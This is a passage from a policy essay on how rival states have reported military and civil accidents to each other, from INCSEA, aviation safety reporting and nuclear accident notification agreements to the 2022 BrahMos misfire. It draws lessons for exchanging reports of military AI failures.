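The usual evidence that INCSEA worked is a fall in incidents from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, repeats this figure from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral, and does not say who counted the incidents. It was probably the US Navy, since American sources dominate the historical record. McKinney criticizes Winkler's book, the leading history of the agreement, for using almost no Russian sources, which leaves open whether Soviet officials thought the Americans were usually to blame.

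Counts of incidents depended on what was considered an incident, which could vary even within one navy. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), a message to the fleet, says that commands were under-reporting incidents with Russia, although they were supposed to report violations within 15 days. An encounter that officers had judged safe and professional by one set of criteria could still count as an INCSEA violation by another. According to the message, the Navy wanted more reports because an incomplete picture "constrains our position" at the annual consultations.

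The incident counts from the 1970s aren't neutral data, because they were gathered for arguments with a rival, and the bias could have run in either direction. For example, the new meetings gave American officers a reason to record Soviet violations they would once have ignored. If they did, the true improvement was larger than the recorded one.

A yearly total also doesn't account for how often the ships met. If close encounters had halved after 1972, incidents would have dropped from 100 to about 50 even if nobody behaved any better. This may have happened. According to Moss's article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler lists American involvement in Vietnam, which brought US and Soviet ships close together, among the causes of the earlier incidents, and American forces left Vietnam in 1973. But that autumn the Yom Kippur War drew nearly 150 American and Soviet warships into the eastern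 Mediterranean, and according to Pedrozo no serious incidents occurred between them. This is only one case, but a shortage of encounters can't easily explain it.

Détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers in the early 1970s, may also explain the drop in incidents. The two governments signed INCSEA at the same summit as their first big nuclear arms agreements, and both may have told their captains to avoid incidents for the sake of the wider relationship. Redden and Saunders note that incidents had already fallen sharply from late 1968 through 1969, before any agreement existed, partly because the United States had expressed concern. But that improvement ended in 1970, while the later one outlasted détente. In 1985, more than five years after the invasion of Afghanistan, Lehman said incidents were still "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

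INCSEA probably reduced dangerous behaviour, although nobody can say by how much. Pedrozo's claim that it "all but eliminated" unsafe manoeuvres goes too far, since 40 incidents a year is still one every nine days. Yuan Zhang, a Chinese historian who studied the American records of the negotiations, argues that both governments cared most about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other aims, and that the agreement changed the form of their confrontation without easing the tension. That may well be right, but an agreement can be useful even if tension remains. An exchange about AI failures could also be worth having if it kept one government from firing missiles in response to an accident, even if the two governments remained as hostile as before.

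### The Black Sea, 1988

In February 1988 two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert the right of innocent passage, which lets ships cross another country's coastal waters if they do not threaten it. Two Soviet warships deliberately bumped them. Griffiths writes that both governments had ordered what their ships did, so there was no misunderstanding for a hotline to clear up. INCSEA's rules did not clearly apply, because they cover only the high seas.

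The yearly review still took place four months later, and the admirals discussed the incident frankly. According to McKinney, when a Soviet admiral called such operations "unnecessarily provocative", the American representative, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and later recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989, at a meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, the Soviet Union acknowledged the right of innocent passage, and the United States accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right so provocatively.

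The bumping is evidence against the claim that INCSEA stopped collisions. The review that followed is among the best arguments for regular meetings, because officers could discuss a case the rules did not cover and report back to governments that had been trading public accusations. It also required an American admiral to concede a point to a Soviet admiral, which is easier to do in private.

### The meetings after 2014 and 2022

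The reviews continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and the United States cut back military contacts. Copp (2016) reported in Stars and Stripes that the US Navy no longer communicated regularly with Russia but still held the annual INCSEA meeting. The 2016 meeting took place in Moscow on 8 June (U.S. Navy, *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*), and the two sides met again in Rhode Island in July 2017. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) records meetings in Moscow in July 2018 and in Washington a year later. Mccurdy (2021), in *U.S., Russia meet to discuss intercepts at air and sea*, reported another in Moscow in May 2021.

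Moss's account suggests that the behaviour was harder to preserve than the meetings. Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in April 2016, two months before that year's review. In February 2017, one flew within 200 yards of the USS Porter at more than 500 knots. That November, four months after the Rhode Island meeting, a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea. Lehman had described a rival that stopped a practice when his navy objected. If Russia's leaders wanted these passes to signal displeasure, an admiral at a review could do little to stop them.

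Part of the trouble was an old disagreement over whether to set fixed minimum distances. Moscow has wanted them since the original negotiations, while Washington has preferred general rules of good conduct. The two sides signed in 1972 only because the Soviets agreed to leave the question for later, and they have never settled it. In 2016 a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet was still complaining that the agreement specified no distances. Moss thinks fixed limits may now make sense, because radar and satellite navigation make distances easy to measure and an American captain who sees hostile intent has an obligation to defend the ship.

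The last meeting that is easy to document took place in May 2021, nine months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But the American message about under-reporting, sent on 8 March 2022, 12 days after the invasion began, told commands to report doubtful cases "ahead of annual INCSEA consultations". The US Navy evidently still expected to meet the Russians, or at least wanted to be ready. Winkler, writing around the agreement's fiftieth anniversary that May, expected no celebrations and argued that the negotiators had designed it for such a time.

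### What the agreement left out

The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven other NATO members that have signed similar agreements with Moscow, so governments evidently found the model useful for incidents when their forces met. But Article VII covers incidents "between ships and aircraft of the Parties", which leaves out everything that goes wrong within one navy. If a Soviet missile cruiser's radar had shown an American attack that was not happening, and an officer had caught the error in time, the agreement would not have required Moscow to mention it. A rule like this would not have covered the near miss with the Chinese cargo ship either, since the American forces never reached the ship.

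INCSEA mentions submerged submarines only to require surface ships exercising with them to display warning signals. It has no rules for encounters between submarines, which one or both sides may want to hide. Smith writes that the United States insisted on the omission. It probably did so because American submarines were following Soviet ones, and any rule about keeping a distance or duty to report a close encounter would have meant discussing where they had been.

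American and Russian submarines still collided after the Soviet Union dissolved. In February 1992 the submarine USS Baton Rouge collided underwater with a Russian submarine near Murmansk, and the two governments disagreed about whether it had happened in Russian waters. In March 1993 the USS Grayling struck a Russian submarine built to carry nuclear missiles in the Barents Sea. Nobody died in either collision. At a summit a few weeks after the second, President Clinton told President Yeltsin that he regretted it and had ordered an inquiry. A collision between surface ships could have gone to the attachés and then to the yearly review, but this one reached the presidents, at a time when relations were unusually good.

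Governments drafting an agreement on AI would be tempted to make the same kind of exception. The systems they would most want to exclude, such as uncrewed submarines and software that searches for an enemy's missile launchers, are also among those whose failures could frighten a rival most.

### The MQ-9 collision, 2023

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted surveillance aircraft, over the Black Sea. The US military said that the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and that one hit its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water. Russia's defence ministry denied any contact and said that the drone had manoeuvred sharply and gone out of control. Russia thus blamed the incident on a failure of the American aircraft, and the United States had to show that the drone had been working properly.

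The United States could do so because the drone had been filming. In the video it released, a fighter closes in, the picture cuts out, and one propeller blade is bent when the picture returns. A crew on board could have described the missing seconds. If the link had failed permanently, the United States would have had telemetry (the technical data a drone sends back) up to the moment of contact and nothing after it. The only witnesses would have been Russian pilots.

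INCSEA fits this case poorly, even though the collision happened over international waters between forces of the two original parties. Article I defines an aircraft as a "military manned" craft and requires a warship to have a crew under naval discipline and a commissioned officer in command. It also counts naval auxiliaries (support vessels) as ships, without those conditions. Read literally, the agreement did not require the Russian pilots to approach the MQ-9 with caution, because the uncrewed MQ-9 was not an aircraft under Article I. An uncrewed patrol boat would not be a warship, and would count as a ship only if it qualified as an auxiliary. Proposals to extend INCSEA to autonomous systems start from this gap. The two governments could change the definitions in a short protocol, as they did for merchant ships in 1973.

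Many of the rules assume that someone is on board, so new definitions would not solve everything. Flag signals and lights are of little use if no one on the other vessel can see or interpret them. An officer understands "caution and prudence" from training, but an engineer would have to turn it into numbers, which would revive the dispute about fixed distances. A related agreement on dangerous military activities, which the superpowers signed in 1989, has the same problem on land. It entitles forces that stray across a border by mistake to contact their defence attaché, to receive proper care and to get help with repairs so that they can leave. The drones that crossed into Poland in 2025 had nobody aboard to ask for any of this or to say whether the crossing was intentional.

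## How does aviation get people to report mistakes, and would that carry over to rival armed forces?

The Incidents at Sea Agreement never required either navy to report a mistake that the other had not seen. American civil aviation has collected reports of such mistakes for 50 years. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send roughly 10,000 reports a month to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Nearly all describe events that fell short of an accident, and many describe the reporter's own errors.

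### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 heavy snow stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and TWA Flight 514 diverted to Dulles. The Boeing 727 was 44 miles from Dulles when a controller cleared it for the approach without giving an altitude. The captain looked at his chart and told the first officer, "Eighteen hundred is the bottom." But 1,800 feet was safe only much nearer the airport. During the descent he noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the stretch they were flying, but he decided that the clearance overrode it. The aircraft hit a mountain about 25 miles from Dulles, killing all 92 people aboard. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, describes the crash in *Boeing 727-231*.

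Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They realised their mistake only after landing, when they reviewed the chart. They reported it through an internal programme United had started that January, which let pilots do so anonymously and without punishment.

The warning stayed inside the airline, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). But according to a 1975 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, the airline did contact FAA staff at the Dulles tower. It came away believing that controllers would wait until a flight was about 30 nautical miles out before clearing it for this approach. It also showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly, so it recommended no changes to the FAA. It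 sent a reminder to its own crews, but TWA's pilots had no way of hearing about the warning.

TWA had warned the FAA in July 1970 that pilots and controllers understood such clearances differently, and called the situation potentially disastrous. The US Air Force had been raising a similar point since 1967. The FAA cautioned its controllers in December 1970, then cancelled the notice the following June. The NTSB listed the FAA's slowness among the factors that contributed to the crash. As with the Patriot's identification faults, the organisation that could have fixed the problem already knew about it. A better reporting system might have saved Flight 514, but only if someone had acted on the reports.

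### Why NASA receives the reports

Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and recommended a system that would give immunity to anyone who reported a hazard. The FAA had already started one in the spring of 1975 and promised not to use reports against the people who filed them, but the promise was not enough. Reynard, then director of ASRS, recalled in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation had misgivings about confessing to the agency that could discipline them.

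The FAA also "recognized that its regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage" people from trusting the programme, according to a passage quoted in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, a pilots' association. It therefore asked NASA, which did aviation research but had no power to punish anyone, to design a new system and receive the reports. NASA opened the system on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in the first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

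NASA's independence from the FAA is limited, because the FAA pays for the system and decides what immunity to offer. But NASA does not let ASRS analysts or managers hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline, and the FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

### From a pilot's form to a corrected chart

The reporter fills in a form and sends it by post or online. The identification strip at the top carries the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are mostly retired pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail.

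Analysts next de-identify the report, removing names, companies, aircraft numbers and anything else that would show who made it. They send the strip back to the reporter with a date stamp, as proof of filing, and keep no copy. If several people reported the same event, the analysts combine their accounts. They then code the report for the public database, and NASA destroys the original.

If a report describes an urgent hazard, the analysts send an alert, also without names, to whoever can fix it. In 2023 one alert concerned a navigation beacon in airspace controlled from Chicago. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and gave a date for correcting it. ASRS has no authority over anyone, so it could not have ordered the correction.

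Analysts also have no authority to investigate. Reynard writes that they may not contact other people to check a reporter's account. NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026), an issue of its monthly safety newsletter, still states that NASA does not verify reports. This causes little trouble in civil aviation, because whoever receives an alert can usually check the chart or the runway sign. A government that received a rival's account of a software failure could rarely inspect the software.

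### What the reporter gets in return

ASRS reporters receive two kinds of protection. Under the first, which Reynard calls "use immunity", the FAA will not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish the people involved. The second, "transactional immunity", protects a reporter even when the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as radar. The FAA may still record the violation, but it imposes no fine and does not suspend the pilot's licence.

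FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the conditions for the second protection. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime or an accident or have shown that the person was unqualified. The FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. The person must also prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have become aware of it.

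Reports about accidents and crimes get neither kind of protection, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The system therefore encourages candour mainly about near misses, where nobody needs to decide who should pay or go to prison.

The original waiver was broader, but the FAA narrowed it in July 1979 after a dispute over whether reporters needed it at all. Reynard thinks keeping the broad version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the programme. He also thinks a reporting system could probably succeed without transactional immunity but not without use immunity. This is moderately good news for rival states. A government is unlikely to forgive a rival for a drone's border crossing just because the rival reported it, but it might agree not to use the report as evidence.

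### What the reports find and what they miss

NASA says it usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. Recent months have been slightly lower, with 8,846 reports in February 2026 and 9,881 in April. Analysts issued 52 alerts in April, or one for every 190 reports received.

The ratio was very different in the first quarter, when the analysts issued 130 alerts from 1,464 reports, about one for every 11. They may have used a lower threshold then, or there may have been many obvious hazards that nobody had written down. The second explanation would be encouraging for armed forces, since a new exchange might reveal many hazards even with few reports.

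ASRS is most useful for explaining why people make mistakes. Reynard found human error in more than 70% of reports, and found that most reporters described their own errors frankly. Accident investigators, by contrast, often have no surviving pilot to ask. Reynard also learned not to dismiss reports that looked trivial, because several together could point to a serious fault. NASA credits the system with considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. But Reynard and NASA both concede that nobody can count the accidents ASRS has prevented.

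The reporting system cannot show how often things go wrong, because people choose whether to report. A pilot who fears a penalty has more reason to file than one who noticed a confusing sign. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that users often treat the database as statistically valid when it is not. Annual reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but this is not evidence that flying became safer, because airlines flew far less in the first year of the pandemic.

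The public database is a further selection, because analysts choose subjectively which reports to include in full, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. Some years ago Linda Connell, then the system's director, told the news organisation InvestigateWest that her staff could fully process only about 20% of reports, on a budget that had not grown since 1997. If a rival state reported three drone failures one year and six the next, the increase could mean that its drones had become less reliable or that its officers had become more honest about reporting failures.

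People also cannot report mistakes they never notice. The United crew noticed the problem when they happened to check their chart after landing. An officer who accepts a machine's wrong identification without consequence may never learn of the error, so voluntary reports would probably understate how often officers trust machines too much.

Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* describes another limit that bears directly on military use. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, ASRS began to receive more reports about aviation security. Staff judged them too sensitive for the ordinary process, and NASA proposed a separate system with stronger protections. A report that a cockpit door does not lock properly, for example, could help a hijacker as well as an airline. If such reports were too sensitive for a trusted American agency to handle in the usual way,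 a military would find it far harder to send a rival a report on how to confuse a targeting system.

### When a crash involves several countries

An annex to the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, which governments signed in Chicago in 1944, sets rules for investigating accidents that involve more than one country. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the annex. The current edition, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), requires the country where an accident happens to investigate it. If the aircraft comes down on the high seas, the country that registered it investigates instead.

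The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each appoint a representative to take part in the accident investigation. A country with a special interest, such as one whose citizens died, may send an expert to visit the scene and receive the final report, as ICAO's news site explains in *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

Under these rules, rival states investigate crashes together. When a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, American investigators took part because the aircraft was American-made, and they helped read its recorders. Three years later, China had still not published a final report. The annex gives foreign experts a place in the investigation, but it cannot force the host country to publish the findings.

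Annex 13 first requires the country where the accident happened to alert the other countries involved "with a minimum of delay". The notice follows a list of 13 items, including the aircraft's type, its position, any dangerous goods on board and how to reach the investigator at any time. The country must not delay the notice because some details are missing. Later, the investigating country sends ICAO a data report in a standard format, with fixed codes for the phase of flight and the type of event, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, a summary by the airline pilots' federation IFALPA.

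The annex also covers near misses. It defines a "serious incident" as one with a high probability of an accident, which differs from an accident "only in the result". It requires investigation of serious incidents involving aircraft above 2,250 kilograms and recommends it for lighter aircraft.

Under Annex 13, the sole aim of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, so investigators may not apportion blame. Countries must keep investigations separate from any court case or disciplinary hearing. Witness statements and cockpit recordings stay protected unless a national authority decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the harm to future investigations. The investigating body must also be independent of the aviation regulator, so that the regulator does not judge its own part in an accident, as the FAA would otherwise have done after the loss of Flight 514.

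None of this covers military aircraft, because Article 3 of the convention excludes "state aircraft", meaning those in military, customs and police service. From 26 November 2026, Annex 13 also applies to some remotely piloted aircraft, but only those with civil certification or a civil operator's authorisation. Article 3 also forbids military aircraft from flying over another country without permission. The drones that crossed into Poland in 2025 may well have broken that rule, but the convention gave Poland and Russia no procedure for finding out why it happened.

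### Two investigations of one military crash

Armed forces have borrowed aviation's practice of separating safety investigations from blame when they investigate their own accidents. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally holds two investigations. A safety board goes first and can promise witnesses confidentiality. The Air Force may use their confidential statements only to prevent accidents, never to discipline anyone. A second board then prepares an account for the public, the courts and the families of the dead. The safety board gives it the wreckage, photographs and flight data but not the confidential statements, so the second board has to interview the witnesses again.

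Lawyers call the protection for the first set of statements safety privilege. The US Supreme Court upheld it in 1984, in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* An Air Force pilot who was badly hurt while ejecting had sued companies that made his equipment, and the companies requested the confidential statements under the Freedom of Information Act. The military argued that witnesses would stop being frank if their words could be used in a lawsuit, and the court let the Air Force withhold the statements.

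Safety privilege gives each armed force honest accounts of mistakes that it could use in an exchange with rivals. But those accounts are hard to share, because the government obtained them by promising to use them only for safety, and a sailor who gave one would probably not expect a foreign navy to read it. The findings on the USS Gettysburg that the Navy published in 2025 came from a command investigation, whose results can be made public. A government could most easily give a rival that kind of report, or the safety board's physical evidence and recommendations without the statements.

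NATO allies have standing agreements on investigating accidents to one another's military aircraft and on exchanging safety information. Many of them fly the same types, so a cracked part in one country's F-16 is a warning to every other country that flies the F-16. Rivals seldom have this reason to share, because they mostly build their own weapons.

Even close allies have withheld evidence from each other's courts. In March 2003, American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a British convoy in Iraq and killed Lance Corporal Matty Hull. The United States gave the British government the cockpit video but would not let a coroner play it in open court. It agreed only after a British newspaper published the recording in February 2007. American officials were apparently more willing to help Britain understand the mistake than to help a court assign responsibility for it.

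### Korean Air Lines Flight 007

The shooting down of KAL 007 in September 1983 tested the civil system between rivals. The Boeing 747 was flying from Anchorage to Seoul when it strayed hundreds of kilometres off course and crossed Soviet territory. A Soviet fighter shot it down near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people aboard. Moscow did not admit the attack until several days later, when it said the airliner had been on a spying mission.

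KAL 007 was a civil aircraft, so the Chicago Convention applied, and ICAO opened an inquiry. Its investigators reported in December 1983 without having seen the flight recorders. They had to use simulations to work out how the crew might have strayed off course, and they found no evidence that the crew knew.

Soviet divers had recovered both recorders in October. The defence minister and the head of the KGB advised the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, to keep this secret, partly because Western governments could use the recordings to support their own version of events. Soviet ships kept pretending to search. President Yeltsin's government disclosed the recovery in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and gave the tapes to ICAO in January 1993.

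ICAO reopened its inquiry and published a second report that year. The crew had probably left the autopilot holding a constant compass heading when it should have been following the navigation computer, and had not noticed for more than five hours. This mistake in using automation looked like espionage to Soviet air-defence officers, who assumed they were tracking an American reconnaissance aircraft and did not try every available means of identifying it.

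An honest early account of the recordings would have corrected that misreading for anyone willing to believe it, but it would also have shown that the Soviet Union had killed 269 people for no good reason. A rule that investigators must not assign blame offers little protection here, because everyone who reads the facts will assign it anyway. ICAO could condemn the shooting, but it could not make the Soviet Union hand over a tape it denied having.

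ICAO was useful once Russia decided to cooperate. It could reopen an existing inquiry, and specialists in Paris could read the recordings because they had been made in a standard form almost ten years earlier. South Korea and the United States would have had more reason to doubt a transcript prepared in Moscow than the Paris reading.

### What rival armed forces could borrow

Aviation's practice of separating mistake reports from punishment carries over most easily within each armed force. A government cannot report a failure that its own soldiers have hidden from it, so the first useful step towards an exchange could be a confidential domestic channel where people who work with military AI can report mistakes. Each state could set one up without the other's permission.

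The same principle would be weaker between governments. Two states could agree that a report is not an admission of liability, and that the recipient will not publish it or use it to justify sanctions. The FAA made a similar promise to pilots and wrote it into its regulations, and NASA destroyed the originals, which made the promise difficult to break. A rival would keep the report and could publish it the next time relations worsened. Its main reason not to would be that it might receive no more reports.

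A standard form would carry over more easily. Governments could adapt Annex 13's list for a drone that has lost contact: what type it is, where it was last seen and heading, whether it carries weapons, whether its operators can still control it, and whom to call. The rule against waiting for complete information would matter more than in civil aviation, because the operators may know little at first.

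A neutral body is much harder to reproduce. NASA could act as an intermediary between pilots and the FAA because all three were subject to American law. No organisation has that kind of authority over the United States and China. A third party could still receive reports from both, but only while both agreed to send them, and the KAL 007 case shows how little it could do if one of them withheld a report.

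ASRS also depends on a very large pool of potential reporters. Removing the name from a report protects a pilot because hundreds of thousands of others could have sent it, but in an exchange between two states, each would know that the other had sent the report. A large pool also makes it harder for an airline to hide an event, since the pilot, the controller and the mechanic can each write to NASA independently. A US lieutenant who sees a drone pick the wrong target might report it in confidence to a military safety office, but could not lawfully send that report to Beijing. Senior officials would decide whether to pass it on, and some might have a reason to withhold it because they had bought the drone.

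## Do states tell rivals the truth about their own accidents?

Governments have promised for more than 50 years to tell one another about certain nuclear accidents. Such accidents are as secret as military AI failures, and a rival could just as easily mistake one for an attack. How well governments have kept their promises is therefore useful evidence of how they might treat AI incidents.

### Three agreements

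The United States and the Soviet Union signed the earliest of these agreements on 30 September 1971, eight months before INCSEA. Each side must immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and could lead to nuclear war. The same duty applies if missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or suffer interference. Each side also gives advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its territory in the other's direction. Urgent messages go over the hotline, and the agreement has no end date.

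The clause on warning systems comes close to a rule about software failures, but it applies only to events that could create a risk of nuclear war. The state whose system failed decides for itself whether there was such a risk. If it decides there was none, other states will not know that the question came up.

Governments adopted a broader convention in Vienna in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to "forthwith notify" any country that radiation from an accident might reach. The state must then send whatever it knows about the release, the weather and the known or assumed cause, and update this as it learns more. Each state must also keep a contact point available at all times and answer follow-up questions promptly where it can.

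The convention requires much less for military accidents. Its list of facilities begins with "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which seems to include reactors on warships, but omits nuclear weapons. For accidents outside the convention's main scope, states "may notify" others. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China said that they would voluntarily report accidents with nuclear weapons too. The convention doesn't cover most near misses, because it applies only if radioactive material has escaped or probably will, and could affect another country.

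India and Pakistan signed the *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons* in New Delhi on 21 February 2007. The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires each country to tell the other immediately about a nuclear weapons accident that could spread fallout to both countries or start a nuclear war between them. They use the hotlines between their foreign secretaries and between their directors of military operations. Neither may share the information with a third country without the other's consent, except where it concerns the environment, public health or safety. *Cooperative measures to support the Indo-Pak Agreement Reducing Risk from Accidents*, a joint study by an Indian and a Pakistani analyst, attributes the agreement to the fear that one side would mistake an accidental detonation for a deliberate attack.

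A drone with a conventional warhead that hit the wrong building would fall outside all three agreements, unless it hit something nuclear.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down KAL 007, the Soviet Union's warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, checked other satellites' readings, and they matched. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. But he had no confirmation from radar or telescopes, and he doubted that the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. He thought the odds that the attack was real were about even, and he reported a false alarm. According to the London think tank Chatham House, later assessments attributed the warning to sunlight reflecting onto the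 satellites' infrared sensors.

The 1971 agreement arguably required Moscow to tell Washington about the alarm, since a warning system had detected unidentified objects. Moscow kept it secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s, from a retired general's memoirs. Soviet officials could have argued that Petrov corrected the mistake before it created any risk of war.

The United States had as much interest as the Soviet Union in getting the fault repaired. But reporting it would have revealed that the Soviet Union could not rely on its warning satellites. Twelve had already failed, although the system had entered service only the year before.

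Officials also had domestic reasons to keep quiet. Petrov said in 2004 that if his superiors had decorated him, someone would have had to take the blame, above all the eminent scientists who had received billions to develop the system. An honest report to Washington would have embarrassed the same people by disclosing the system's fault.

The Americans had behaved much the same way. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training program that made computers at the US air-defence headquarters show a large Soviet missile attack. The press found out, and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent President Carter a private message of concern.

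### Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later a radiation alarm sounded at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station more than 1,000 kilometres away, and its staff worked out that the contamination had come from outside the plant. When Swedish diplomats asked Moscow, Soviet officials at first denied knowing of an accident. That evening the state news agency published a few sentences admitting one. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak publicly about it until 14 May.

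The Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl accident only after foreign instruments had detected it. This broke no duty under the 1986 convention, which did not exist yet. A duty to report might have shortened the delay, although officials who hoped nobody would notice would still have been tempted to wait.

In August 1986, Soviet scientists gave a meeting in Vienna a detailed account of the Chernobyl accident that was far franker than many Western specialists had expected. It put most of the blame on the reactor's operators. In 1992 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised its earlier conclusions and gave more weight to the reactor's design. One flaw was that the control rods could briefly speed up the reaction when operators inserted them to stop it. Soviet specialists had seen this happen at another plant in 1983. The Vienna account was mostly true, but it protected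 a design that the Soviet Union was still using in other reactors. A government with hundreds of the same drone in service might also prefer to blame the crew for an AI failure.

Moscow was quicker to disclose an accident in the autumn of 1986 than it had been after Chernobyl that spring. On 3 October an explosion crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles, in the Atlantic east of Bermuda. Gorbachev told President Reagan about it the next day. He was due to meet Reagan in Iceland a week later, and after Chernobyl he had good reason to want to look open. He also had little chance of hiding a damaged submarine that had surfaced in an ocean heavily patrolled by American forces.

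### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 21 December 1994 Norway's foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo to say that scientists would launch three research rockets from the island of Andøya between 15 January and 10 February. US European Command says the notice went to 30 countries, including Russia. When the largest of the rockets took off on 25 January, the Russian radar crews watching for missiles were not expecting it.

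The rocket's planned altitude was 1,500 kilometres, and in theory it could have reached Russia, according to the Nuclear Museum in New Mexico. The alarm reached President Yeltsin. Russian observers soon saw that the rocket was heading away from their airspace. Accounts differ on how close Yeltsin came to ordering an attack, but EUCOM describes a general consensus that he recognised there was no danger.

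The museum says the notice was probably lost through a bureaucratic error. Alternatively, Russian officials may have received it and seen nothing unusual. Norway had launched more than 600 rockets from Andøya, but none as large as this one. The letter said the rocket had four stages, but most of the text was a warning to ships about where the spent stages would fall. It did not mention that the rocket was bigger than the earlier ones or might resemble a missile on radar.

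Norway also told the embassies in its letter that they need not reply, so it had no way of finding out that its warning had not reached the radar crews. A notification about a drone could fail in the same way if an embassy or foreign ministry received it and nobody passed it to the officer watching the screen. The sender would need an acknowledgement from someone in that officer's chain of command. The message should also describe what the rival is about to see. "A large aircraft is approaching your coast and will not answer the radio" is more useful to an air-defence crew than the aircraft's model number.

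Norway was honest, had nothing to hide and notified Russia five weeks before its 1995 rocket launch. Russia was also on fairly good terms with the West at the time. A government reporting an AI failure would probably have only minutes to do so, and the country receiving the report might already suspect it of planning an attack.

### The missile that landed in Pakistan, 2022

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. A similar accident happened in 1986, when a Soviet missile flew off course and landed in China. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* reconstructs the Indian case from official statements and public evidence.

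Pakistan's air force detected a fast-moving object over India at 18:43:43 local time. The object turned north-west, crossed the border three minutes later and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29, after flying 124 kilometres inside Pakistan at well over twice the speed of sound. It carried no warhead and hurt nobody. It was very probably a BrahMos, a cruise missile that India developed with Russia. The BrahMos does not appear to have a self-destruct mechanism, so the launch crew could only wait for it to come down. This was a complete loss of control, although nobody has blamed AI for it.

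According to Pakistani officials, India did not use any of the military hotlines. Pakistan's armed forces announced the crash on 10 March. The next day India's defence ministry said that a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had fired the missile. It called the incident "deeply regrettable" and announced an inquiry (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022).

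A hotline call would have had little chance of reaching the right Pakistani officer before the missile hit the ground, but it could have helped in the hours afterwards. Pakistan stopped all military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and reportedly put frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert. The bases stayed on alert until the afternoon of 14 March, three days after India's statement explaining the incident, so Pakistani commanders evidently did not consider the matter settled.

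India probably broke no written promise. The 2007 agreement covers accidents relating to nuclear weapons, and this missile was unarmed. The agreement was also near the end of a term. *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017) announced an extension from 2017 to 2022, and the agreement's anniversary fell about two weeks before the launch. A 2005 agreement requires each country to give at least 72 hours' notice of a missile test, but it applies to ballistic missiles, which a BrahMos is not, and nobody had planned a test. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) contrasts India's 48-hour delay with that requirement.

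India first blamed a malfunction, but within weeks officials were blaming human error. *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch* (Kadidal, 2022) reports that in August the air force announced that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and it dismissed them. The Federation of American Scientists points out that India had signed a $375 million contract in January to sell the BrahMos to the Philippines, and that a faulty missile would have been harder to sell than a badly supervised one. Human error may still be the true explanation, but the government had a commercial reason to prefer it, and Pakistan could see that.

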